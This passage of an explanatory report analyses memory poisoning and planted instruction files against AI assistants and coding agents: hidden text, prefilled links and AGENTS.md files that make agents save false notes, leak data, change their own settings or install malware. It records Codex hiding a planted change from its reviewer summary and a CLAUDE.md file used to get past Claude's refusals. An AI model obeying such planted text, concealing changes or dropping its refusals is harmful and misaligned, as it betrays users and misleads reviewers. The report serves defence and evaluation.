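So the agent carried out the attacker's order in under 8% of later tasks, even though Graphiti almost always saved it. The storage rate shouldn't be multiplied in, because the retrieval rate already accounts for the runs in which Graphiti saved nothing.

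Summarising seems to have stopped many of the attacks on Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session. A planted instruction may not survive as a fact. Graphiti keeps the original session but normally returns relations from its graph, which can omit the instruction. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored session contained the instruction word for word, but the returned relations did not. A-MEM, by contrast, searches notes that can contain much of the original session. Memora retrieves extracted facts and then adds the sessions they came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve a planted instruction.

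Yang and colleagues then had another model rewrite the order, using feedback from trial runs with each memory system. The agent obeyed the rewritten order in a larger share of later tasks, with increases of 2 to 31 percentage points depending on the memory system. Letta had the largest increase, from 15% to 46%. Its retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but once the agent had retrieved the order, it obeyed 64% of the time instead of 24%.

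The attack's success also depends on the model. When the agent and memory system ran on GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved the rewritten instruction for 38% of tasks, but the agent followed it in only 0.3% of all later tasks.

In a more realistic test, the team first filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then obeyed the order in at most 5.3% of later tasks with any system, and never with Letta. But each run had about 21 later tasks on average, so a low rate per task can still affect many users. With Memora, the agent obeyed at least once in 45% of runs.

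An agent that obeys a planted instruction may also save a record of doing so, which creates another copy. In the first set of A-MEM runs, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original record would not remove them.

### Sleeper memories about the user

Consumer assistants usually save notes about the user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on these notes that they call sleeper memory poisoning. The user gives the assistant a document or web page that contains hidden text, and the assistant saves a false note about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading finished files to a certain address. The note need not affect anything until the user makes a related request weeks later. Unlike MINJA, the attack works even when every user has a separate memory,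 because the victim's own assistant writes the note.

The researchers reused one form of attack with many documents and false notes. When the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false notes about preferences, beliefs and personal details, and 91.5% of those meant to influence an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the first kind but only 6.5% of the second, and often told the user about the hidden text.

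Many products leave the choice of what to keep to a separate memory manager, a second model that reads the conversation. Using a manager lowered the rate for notes about actions from 91.5% to 46.5% with GPT-5.5. The false note had to enter the conversation and then be saved by the manager.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use separately, so that models which saved few notes still had enough for a fair test. They asked each model directly to remember the attacker's claim, and borrowed another model's wording if it refused. When a later agent task was related to the note, the memory manager retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time, and the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. For unrelated tasks, the figures were 13% to 18% and 6% to 17%. (The paper's introduction describes the 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the rate of use.)

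The agents in *Hidden in Memory* acted on planted notes much more often than those in MemoryDojo. Half of the tasks in *Hidden in Memory* were chosen to suit the note. A false preference can also pass for useful background while the agent does what the user asked, whereas an order to email a stranger is unrelated to most tasks.

When the researchers combined the steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. Claude's low storage rate of 6.5% limits the result, since multiplying it by the rates for the other two steps, 94% and 60%, gives less than 4%.

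Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some of their successful attacks by hand on the products' websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the team chose attacks that had already worked, these aren't general success rates. The results put the saving step at the level of *researchers' demonstration on a live product*. The results for later use of the saved notes come from simulated conversations and tasks, so they remain at *laboratory test*, as do MINJA and MemoryDojo. A Microsoft report from February 2026 describes attempts outside research to manipulate assistants' memories for profit.

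### Where the memories go in the context

Products put memories in different parts of the model's context, so the same planted note can have more authority as an instruction in one product than in another. Pulipaka and colleagues worked out where commercial assistants put memories largely from leaked system prompts, so some details may be wrong or out of date.

| Set-up | Where the memories go | Instruction status of planted text |
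|---|---|---|
| MINJA's agents | Before the new request, as examples of past cases | *Data only* |
| MemoryDojo's agents | In front of the user's request | *Injected instruction* |
| ChatGPT, as reconstructed | In a separate system message | *Changed instructions* for a standing order, *data only* for a false fact |
| Claude, as reconstructed | Inside the main system message, with a warning that they may be malicious | The same as for ChatGPT |

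MINJA gets the grade *data only* for the same reason as AgentPoison, and the grade again understates the danger. The attacker can't edit the system prompt, but in ChatGPT and Claude, a planted note about what the user "always wants" appears among the operator's instructions.

Placement also determines whether the agent has to retrieve anything. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as putting every stored memory into the context. If so, even an irrelevant false note reaches the model in every conversation, and the attacker avoids the retrieval step, where Graphiti lost two thirds of its planted orders.

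The set-up also affected how many false notes GPT-5.5 saved. It saved nearly all of them in the one modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in those modelled on Claude and Gemini. The researchers found no memory-writing tool in the published Gemini prompts, so they added a simple one of their own. The results for the Gemini set-up may therefore not reflect the real product.

### Checks before saving

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check requests for MINJA attacks. Told to look for claims that one patient's data was under another's, it caught 131 of 135 attack requests on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping or multiple-choice agents. Told to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on MIMIC-III and 53 of 135 on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III requests. An agent that refused to save two thirds of its genuine cases would lose much of the benefit of its memory.

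Sunil and colleagues instead gave each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the code looked safe, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether the answer matched the correct one in the dataset. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave each of them a perfect score, but 54 of the 82 were poisoned. The test also favoured the defence, because an agent in real use doesn't normally have the correct answer to check against.

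Instructions in the system prompt worked better against sleeper memories, though not for every model. A plain rule against saving memories from outside text lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 88.6% to zero on notes about preferences and beliefs, but GPT-5.5's only from 99.8% to 94.6%. Pulipaka and colleagues then used software to improve the rule's wording, which brought every model's rate down to 6.2% or less. When they adapted the attack to the new rule, Kimi K2.6's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, while Claude's and Gemini's stayed at zero.

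Models with these rules still saved what users directly asked them to remember, so the downside seems small. Users who want the assistant to remember details from an uploaded CV might have more trouble, since the rules are meant to stop it from saving information from uploaded documents.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to detect the attacks. A model that scanned documents for hidden text located it well, with a best score above 0.96 out of 1. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could also separate poisoned documents from clean ones but, like RevPRAG, they need access to the model's internals.

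Checking each record separately can miss records that only do harm together. MemPoison, a benchmark of 1,227 cases published by Gao and colleagues in July 2026, shares its name with an attack from a May 2026 paper. According to Yang and colleagues, the benchmark shows that filters can let through records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves several of them at once or when something later triggers them. *MemIncept*, an attack presented at ICML 2026, uses a set of harmless-looking requests whose records jointly push the agent towards the attacker's goal.

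### Limits on retrieval and action

An operator can also restrict which records the agent retrieves. Sunil and colleagues designed their system to trust records less as they age and to leave out those with low trust scores. Neither of their tests showed any benefit, because the memory was empty in the first and every poisoned record had a perfect score in the second. Dong and colleagues point out that a MINJA attacker could plant her records shortly before the victim's request. Reducing trust with age would also exclude old records that are still correct.

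Retrieving fewer records helped in the re-evaluation, where GPT-4o-mini made the mistake 7% of the time with three records and 38% with ten. But the improvement depended on having correct records about the same patient, and retrieving fewer records gives the agent fewer examples to learn from. Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over an account. But it also prevents one doctor's agent from benefiting from another doctor's solved cases, and it doesn't stop sleeper memories.

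There is less evidence on defences at the moment of action, but a warning that memories may be malicious doesn't seem to be enough. The set-up modelled on Claude includes such a warning, yet in conversations related to the false note, the note still influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers 69% of the time once it was in the model's context.

Ordinary software could do the checking for some attacks. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that a patient's records have moved against a database that the agent can't change. They propose doing this before a memory is saved, but the check could also run before each lookup. A simpler rule would block the agent from opening a patient's file unless that patient's number is in the request. This would stop the swap from patient A to patient B without deleting any memories, but it would add a step for staff when two records really have been merged.

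A memory that a user prefers a certain brand can't be checked against a database. The user could check it by reviewing what the assistant has saved, but Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test user review, correction or deletion as defences.

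## Summarize with AI links that write to assistants' memory

In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, false memories came from text hidden in documents that users gave their assistants. Companies have found a simpler way to write to an assistant's memory, using a link on their website that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were using such links to get assistants to remember and favour them, and named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

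### From a click to a later recommendation

Suppose the online shop puts a "Summarize with AI" button under a blog post about descaling kettles. The button links to an AI assistant's website, and the link's address contains a request that the assistant copies into its input box. Most major assistants accept requests this way. Here, the request is to summarize the post and then remember the shop as a trusted source on kitchen equipment.

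According to Microsoft, these requests run automatically when the visitor clicks. The visitor gets the summary he wanted, and if the assistant also follows the second half of the request, it saves a note about the shop. When he asks weeks later which coffee machine to buy, the assistant loads the note with his other memories and may recommend the shop's machines over better ones. He has little reason to connect this answer with a click on a page about kettles.

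Models give the user's words priority over fetched text, and these links exploit that by presenting the company's text as the user's own message. The model can't detect from the wording that the visitor didn't write it, because people do ask assistants to remember sources they like. But the assistant's software can record that the text came from a link, show the whole request and wait for the visitor to press send.

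Most of the examples Microsoft published ask for a summary and add a clause calling the site trusted or authoritative. The most aggressive ones put a whole advertisement into memory, including the product's features. Several promoted health or finance sites, and one involved a security vendor. Microsoft also worries that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers post there. If so, a company that promotes itself this way could also help anyone who plants false comments on its pages.

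### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over a 60-day period. By Microsoft's own figures, they found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries, that tried to write promotional material to an assistant's memory. Every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers.

Microsoft counted links in email, so it probably missed companies whose links nobody emailed. It describes the trend as mainly one of buttons on websites, with some links also arriving by email. Microsoft doesn't report how many AI-related links it reviewed, so the share that were manipulative can't be calculated. The search may also have missed prompts with unusual wording. Microsoft says that all the prompts contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but its search may have looked for such words,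 as the queries it published for its customers do.

OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, wrongly refers to more than 50 companies, apparently confusing companies with prompts. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) correctly gives the report's figures of 50 prompts and 31 organisations. The number of prompts and the number of sources can differ far more in other studies. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 541 copies of an instruction telling AI systems to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject, all on one host.

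A second error concerns harm. Microsoft opens with a story about a chief financial officer whose company commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned memory. Microsoft says the case is hypothetical and the provider's name fictitious, but Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* retells it as a real event. The OECD summary classifies the whole affair as an incident with realised harm, partly because Microsoft tracked actual attempts.

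Microsoft counted only attempts. It didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note or how many recommendations changed, although it published a query that some customers can use to find clicks on such links. Its one illustration of the saving step shows a popular assistant listing a made-up website among its memories as a trusted source, but doesn't show a later recommendation. Microsoft adds that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

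The evidence level is therefore *attempts by others observed in use*. To learn how much these links influence people, researchers would have to measure saving, retrieval and use separately, as Pulipaka and colleagues did in the laboratory.

### Free tools and an undisclosed request

Microsoft traced the links to free tools, including a package of ready-made website code called CiteMET. The CiteMET method comes from a marketer, Yesilyurt (2025), who described it in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* as "SEO for AI memory" (search engine optimisation) and offered a free link generator and a WordPress plugin. LLMrefs, the company behind one CiteMET tool, promises in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* to build a customer's brand into AI memory.

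Yesilyurt clearly intended a delayed effect. He suggests, for example, that a retailer promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that assistants already have its brand in memory when customers start asking what to buy. He shows charts of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as evidence that the method works. But visits don't show that an assistant saved anything, because a reader who opens a page in ChatGPT may click through to it from the summary.

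Many of the buttons he suggests include no request about memory. Useful examples include asking the assistant to adapt a recipe to a reader's diet or to explain some code. In an article on the plugin, Search Engine Journal objected to the hidden memory request, arguing that it is a "nudge" only if the site discloses it.

The same article describes a test of the claim that the buttons build a site's authority with AI systems in general. The writer asked ChatGPT from an account that had no memory of the site, and ChatGPT didn't cite it. One informal trial is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect if each note affects only the person who clicked. The shop would need a click from every visitor it wanted to influence, whereas a false web page can mislead anyone whose search finds it. But the note can outlast the button, because removing the link from the website doesn't delete what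 a visitor's assistant has already saved.

It isn't clear who should police these links. Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. The rules might apply to a link that opens Google's own AI search, but Google doesn't control links that write to ChatGPT's memory. Microsoft advises users to hover over the buttons to see the full address, and to check their assistant's saved memories occasionally and delete any they don't recognise.

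### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

The companies in Microsoft's study wanted recommendations, but planted memories can also be used to steal data. In 2024 Johann Rehberger found a way to do this in ChatGPT's macOS app, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The user had to have ChatGPT read an untrusted document or website, where instructions made it save a memory. That memory then made ChatGPT send everything the user typed, and every reply, to the attacker's server, including in new conversations. ChatGPT sent the data in requests for an image that could be invisible, so the user might notice nothing.

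Rehberger had already told OpenAI in May 2024 that a website could plant false memories. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He reported the full attack in June, and in September OpenAI fixed the flaw that let the data out. He warned at the time that websites and documents could still write to the memory. His paper *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a further version in which the compromised assistant kept contacting a server for new instructions, so an attacker could change them long after the initial attack.

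Blocking one route for leaking data didn't stop the leaks. Radware, a security vendor, reports in *ZombieAgent* that it also got ChatGPT to leak data after the user shared a malicious file. In one form of the attack, the file wrote instructions to ChatGPT's memory that made it carry out the attacker's task before answering each question.

### A false biography in Gemini

Google's Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted material, a safeguard that ChatGPT apparently lacked. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got around this by delaying the save until the user's next message, which Gemini treated as permission. Gemini saved to memory that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

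The attack on Gemini required more user action than the one on ChatGPT. The user had to upload the attacker's document, ask for a summary and then reply to a question at the end of it. Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved the memory, with a link to the page where the user could delete it. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger reports no fix in his post, though he says the product team might still make one.

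Google had responded to an earlier attack much as OpenAI did. Techzine reports that Google restricted the links Gemini could display, which closed the known route for stealing data but didn't solve the underlying problem of delayed instructions. Restricting links is a reasonable way to stop data theft quickly, but it doesn't protect against a false memory meant only to change a recommendation, because that attack doesn't send data out.

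Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants. Permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes of threat.

### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

The third kind of product is a cloud service on which companies build their own agents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents with the service's memory feature turned on. At the end of each session, this feature uses a language model to summarise the conversation, saves the summary, and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

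In the test, an attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link to a malicious page. The page's hidden text targeted the model that writes the summary, so the assistant's visible reply looked normal. The summary included the attacker's instructions under a made-up topic. When the user returned a few days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it correctly and also sent the details to the attacker.

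Unit 42 used Amazon's standard prompts but left its optional protection, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Unit 42 says the attack doesn't exploit a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that customers can prevent it by enabling existing protections, and Unit 42 agrees that these stop this particular attack. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection of its own. The platform was real, but the assistant was a minimally protected test system with no actual customers. This makes it a weaker example of a *researchers' demonstration on a live product* than Rehberger's tests, which used the same apps as the public.

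### Facts, preferences and orders

These attacks often begin as an *injected instruction*, because the assistant follows someone else's request to save a note. The saved note is then graded like a sleeper memory. A false ten-year guarantee on the shop's kettles is *data only*, but a standing instruction to recommend the shop first can count as *changed instructions*.

Preferences fall between facts and orders. A note that the user trusts the shop's advice is worded as a fact, but it may work almost as well as an order because an assistant is supposed to act on its user's preferences. This is probably why the companies ask only to be treated as a trusted source in so many of their prompts. Such a request also looks more innocent.

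Products don't necessarily keep remembered facts separate from instructions. Microsoft says that assistants can remember preferences, details of past work and explicit instructions, and that Copilot displays its memories as saved facts. Bedrock put Unit 42's whole summary into the system instructions, whatever it contained. Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, describes an agent's memory as a "persistent retrieval and instruction layer" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). His example is MemoryTrap, an attack on the coding agent Claude Code that reached both the agent's memory and other sources of trusted instructions. The flaw it exploited has since been fixed.

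An assistant could load saved facts separately, as information with no authority over its behaviour. But users want their saved preferences and rules to have some authority, so memory would be much less useful if the assistant ignored them all.

### Widespread promotion and rarer crime

Microsoft concluded in February 2026 that the scale and variety of its cases suggested the technique was already widespread. But nine months later, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, thought attackers weren't yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most known examples came from researchers.

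Microsoft and Kasabji could both be right, because they are partly talking about different people. The 31 companies Microsoft described were legitimate businesses looking for customers, whereas Kasabji meant attackers. MITRE grades memory poisoning as Demonstrated rather than Realized, which seems closer to Kasabji's view.

A shop that plants memories in assistants can add a button to every page at almost no cost, gain a little whenever it works, and wait months for a sale. A fraudster usually wants money sooner, and may do better by posting false phone numbers where AI search will find them. Criminals are also harder to count, because a promotional prompt has to name the company behind it, while a thief has every reason to choose an unremarkable domain and avoid words such as "trusted source".

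This doesn't fully justify Microsoft's word "widespread". Finding 31 companies in two months shows that the practice has spread beyond a few experimenters, but not how common it is among businesses. In a broader survey, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions, roughly 1,500 of them meant to manipulate reputations. In tests with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. But the survey is of limited help here, because it searched pages and server responses for phrases such as orders to ignore previous instructions. It would probably have missed a link containing a polite request to remember a shop.

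The best evidence would come from assistants' saved memories, which only the AI companies can examine at scale. If the companies recorded which memories came from pre-filled links, they could count how many of these attempts worked.

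## Planted instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent loads an instruction file as standing orders when it starts work in the file's folder, so an attacker who adds or changes such a file writes the agent's orders directly. Unlike a "Summarize with AI" link, this attack doesn't depend on the assistant following a request to save a note. Its instruction status is *changed instructions*.

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Its researchers then used similar files to take over two popular coding agents in tests. Nobody has established who wrote the customer's file or how it got onto the computer.

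### Why agents follow these files

Suppose the online shop's developers use a coding agent to maintain its website. They keep an AGENTS.md file in the project folder that lists which tools to use and how to run the tests, so they don't have to repeat this every session. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer David (2026) cites OpenAI's documentation that its agent Codex reads these files before doing any work. If Codex can't find the top folder of a project, it checks the folder where the user started it. Codex recognises the file by its name and location, so it treats a stranger's AGENTS.md in the right place the same as the developers' own.

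An instruction file reaches the model whatever the user asks, unlike a planted passage in a RAG collection. It also has more authority than a retrieved document, because an agent that ignored its project's rules would be of little use. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes this authority as part of the design.

In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, a demonstration for the security company Backslash, Waizman (2026) ran Codex in a mode meant for unattended work. Codex carried out the instructions planted in AGENTS.md before it started on the user's request. In a demonstration by another vendor, Prompt Security (*When your repo starts talking*), the code editor VS Code automatically loaded an AGENTS.md file and its agent emailed internal data to an outsider.

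Ordinary documentation can have almost as much influence when the user wants the agent to follow it. Most software projects have a README file with setup instructions. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a malicious step to 500 of these files and had agents set up the projects. The attack succeeded about 84% of the time when the step was worded as a direct command. This kind of *injected instruction* takes effect only if a task leads the agent to the README, whereas the same step in an AGENTS.md file would reach the agent in every session in that folder.

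### The file in the Downloads folder

The case began when Forever Security's software stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The company says none of the package's code ran, and it reports no harm to the customer.

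Some press accounts are more definite about the file's origin than the evidence allows. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser picked it up from a compromised website. But David notes that the company told BleepingComputer it couldn't determine how the file had arrived. The researchers built a page that delivers such a file, so a website could have put it there, but they haven't shown that this is what happened.

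TechRadar also attributes an order to steal login tokens to the customer's file. In the account given by Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the token theft came from a second file, which the researchers wrote themselves to test Anthropic's Claude Code. These are the three sets of events, with Forever Security's own figures:

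| | Customer's computer | Codex tests | Claude Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | Unknown | The same unknown author | Forever Security's researchers |
| What the agent did | Tried to install a malicious package | Changed its own settings, then installed a package | Changed a setting, which sent the user's login token to the researchers' server |
| How often it worked | Blocked in the one known case | Over 90% of attempts | About 50% of attempts |

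Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* notes that success depends on an agent's configuration and permissions, so the rates may not apply to every installation.

It is also unclear how much damage the package would have done. According to David, function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS feature to start the installation. If the customer had a Mac, the attack might have failed even without the block. By 26 October, npm listed only a security placeholder under the package's name.

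The tests count as a *researchers' demonstration on a live product*. The customer's file is a single case of *attempts by others observed in use*. Its link to a known malware campaign suggests that a real attacker wrote it, but the author is unknown, so it could still be a stray test file.

### How exposed users are

A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems prompt the user before running a program from the internet, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. BleepingComputer tried the researchers' demonstration page and received a harmless AGENTS.md. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without a prompt by default, though they display a notification, while Brave prompted first. A person at the screen might notice the notification, but an agent browsing on its own could visit the page with nobody watching.

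The user must then start a coding agent in Downloads, perhaps to tidy the folder or work on a new file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Help Net Security explains that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code started from Downloads more than 1,300 times on these customers' computers. These are the vendor's own figures. The first counts customers, which can be whole companies, so a company with a thousand developers would presumably count even if only one of them worked this way. The post's summary for managers instead says that half of the companies had employees using these assistants at all,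 which is a different claim.

### How one change lasts

In the Codex tests, the planted AGENTS.md had its most lasting effect by getting Codex to add an entry to its own settings, which apply to the whole computer. From then on, every Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the AGENTS.md would not remove that entry, and neither would blocking the package after Codex had changed its settings.

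This also makes the attack more reliable. The attacker needs the model to comply only once, because ordinary software then applies the setting. An instruction works only when the model follows it, and Codex sometimes didn't.

Claude Code was harder to compromise. It normally asks a person to approve a settings change of this kind, and it often refused changes that looked wrong. When the attack worked, Claude Code sent its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. The researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the user's computer. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could pose as the model and send it commands.

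Help Net Security reports that the settings change worked in about half of the tests, and that running code within the same session, through a helper agent, worked in about a fifth. Clubic reports less precisely that Claude Code completed the whole chain in about half.

Criminals have already used agents' settings to keep malware running. *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a post on a developers' site, describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that left a command in a project's settings. The command ran whenever someone opened the project in an editor or started a session with the agent. Removing the poisoned package did not remove the command. The post is a weak source on its own, but it names three security companies that traced the same files. As with the fake cryptocurrency servers, the attack worked without the model having to follow any planted text.

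### Instructions that arrive with the code

Developers probably get someone else's instruction file more often through a shared project, since the file comes with the code. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security described an attack on such files, which it called the Rules File Backdoor, in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. The researchers hid instructions in a rules file using characters that people can't see but a model can read. When a user asked for a simple web page, the agent added a script from an outside address and did not mention it in its reply.

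This was a researchers' demonstration on a live product, and Pillar Security reported no victims. Unlike in the Downloads case, the attacker needs someone to accept or copy her project, but the file can then affect every developer who works on that project. Developers also copy instruction files between projects, which Google Cloud identifies as a supply-chain risk.

An attacker can use a software library to plant the instruction file. NVIDIA researchers built a malicious library and added it to a small test project. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer.

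OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of a compromised library, and NVIDIA accepts that such a library already runs the attacker's code. The attack adds little access, but it gives the attacker a way to alter other code and hide the changes, because they appear as Codex's own work, with a summary that a busy reviewer may rely on.

Attackers can also use an instruction file to control their own agent. *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, summarises a 2026 report by the security company Check Point on one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude at first refused to help, so the attacker put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in a CLAUDE.md file, and Claude adopted them in every later session. Check Point counted 1,088 typed requests, which led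 the AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

In the Mexico case, which caused real harm, the attacker was the agent's user and wrote the instruction file openly, rather than planting it on a victim's system. The case shows that an instruction file can weaken a model's refusals across sessions, which would also matter if a stranger had written the file.

### Grok's changed prompt and Lilli's writable prompts

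Operators of public chatbots and company assistants also store standing instructions in the system prompt. Someone who changes that prompt can affect every user at once. In May 2025, after such a change, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X.

xAI said in a statement on X that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's X account, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

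The status is *changed instructions*, and the change took effect on a product in public use. By xAI's account, the weakness was in its control over who could edit the prompt. This wasn't poisoning by an outsider who got text into a source. Users noticed quickly because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. A prompt that told an assistant to favour one company's products could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

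In March 2026 the security company CodeWall said that its software agent had found a flaw that let it read from and write to the database of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and according to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten them without changing the program's code.

CodeWall did not report changing a prompt, and there is no public evidence that anyone else did. McKinsey said it had fixed the flaw and its investigation had found no sign of unauthorised access to client data. That finding does not establish whether anyone altered the assistant's prompts. To check, an investigator would need a record of every change to the prompts or a trusted copy to compare them with.

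### Disputes over responsibility

When Pillar Security reported the Rules File Backdoor, Cursor said that users were responsible for the risk, and GitHub said that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. GitHub later added a warning to files that contain hidden characters, which helps users with that review.

Folder trust has caused a similar dispute. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* examined three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, in which a user's approval of a project folder carries over to later sessions. Antunovic writes there that Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as informational, Google marked it as something it would not fix, and none of the three companies changed its product in response.

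Folder approval came up again when Forever Security reported flaws in the browsers built into coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the tools first ask users to trust a project folder. Forever Security researcher Gal Weizman replied that agents are unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone approves and the prompt gives "zero protection". Anthropic was not entirely consistent, since it accepted a report from Noma Security that arrived a day after the one it had declined.

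Vendors have been more willing to fix flaws that let an attacker's command run before the user can object. Check Point found that Claude Code settings files could start a command or a malicious MCP server when someone opened a project. ETN reports that these flaws have been fixed, but Check Point considers agents' automatic trust in project files a wider problem.

Forever Security itself argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch in the Downloads case, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This seems too generous, since the companies chose which folders an agent takes instructions from and could exclude Downloads without affecting many real projects. They could also have the agent ask before it follows an instruction file that a browser has downloaded. The agent could recognize these files by the mark that operating systems can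 already add to downloads to warn users about programs. This check would miss a malicious file in a copied project, because the usual tools for copying code don't add the mark.

### Trust prompts and reviewed files

A folder's contents can change after a user approves it in a trust prompt. The Downloads folder is an extreme case because websites keep adding files to it. Forkast describes a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker carry out this kind of "rug pull" by replacing a harmless MCP configuration after the user had approved it.

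An agent could instead pin its instruction and settings files, as an application can pin tool descriptions, and ask the user again if a file appears or changes. This would have caught the new file in Downloads and the one written by NVIDIA's library. But developers edit these files often, and if the prompt appears after every small edit, they will probably click through it as readily as Weizman says they do now.

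Review by another person fits more easily into how developers work, since many teams already review code changes. Forkast recommends mandatory review for agents' configuration folders. However, reviewers would miss the hidden characters in the Rules File Backdoor if their viewer didn't reveal them.

Visible instructions are hard to spot too. In the README study, 15 people each checked three documents for anything unusual. Help Net Security reports that none of them identified the malicious instructions. Of the 45 reviews, 24 had no comment about unusual content, 18 dealt only with grammar or wording, and three raised a vague concern. A reviewer who knows that the file contains instructions for an agent might do better.

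Automatic scanners had trouble with the same documents. Rule-based scanners often flagged legitimate READMEs, which are full of commands and file paths. AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed malicious instructions, particularly in linked files. Scanning an AGENTS.md file is unlikely to be easier, because even a harmless one consists of instructions.

### Signatures and read-only settings

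A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the shop's agent accepted only instruction files signed by a senior developer, it would ignore a file dropped by a website or written by a library. It would still follow a malicious file that the developer had signed by mistake. The signing key would also have to be out of the agent's reach, or an attacker could use a planted instruction to make the agent sign the next malicious file.

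Signatures are less practical for developers who try out many strangers' projects. A valid signature from an unknown author only proves that the author wrote the file. For those projects, it is safer to treat the instruction file as ordinary text until someone has read it, although the agent then misses some useful guidance.

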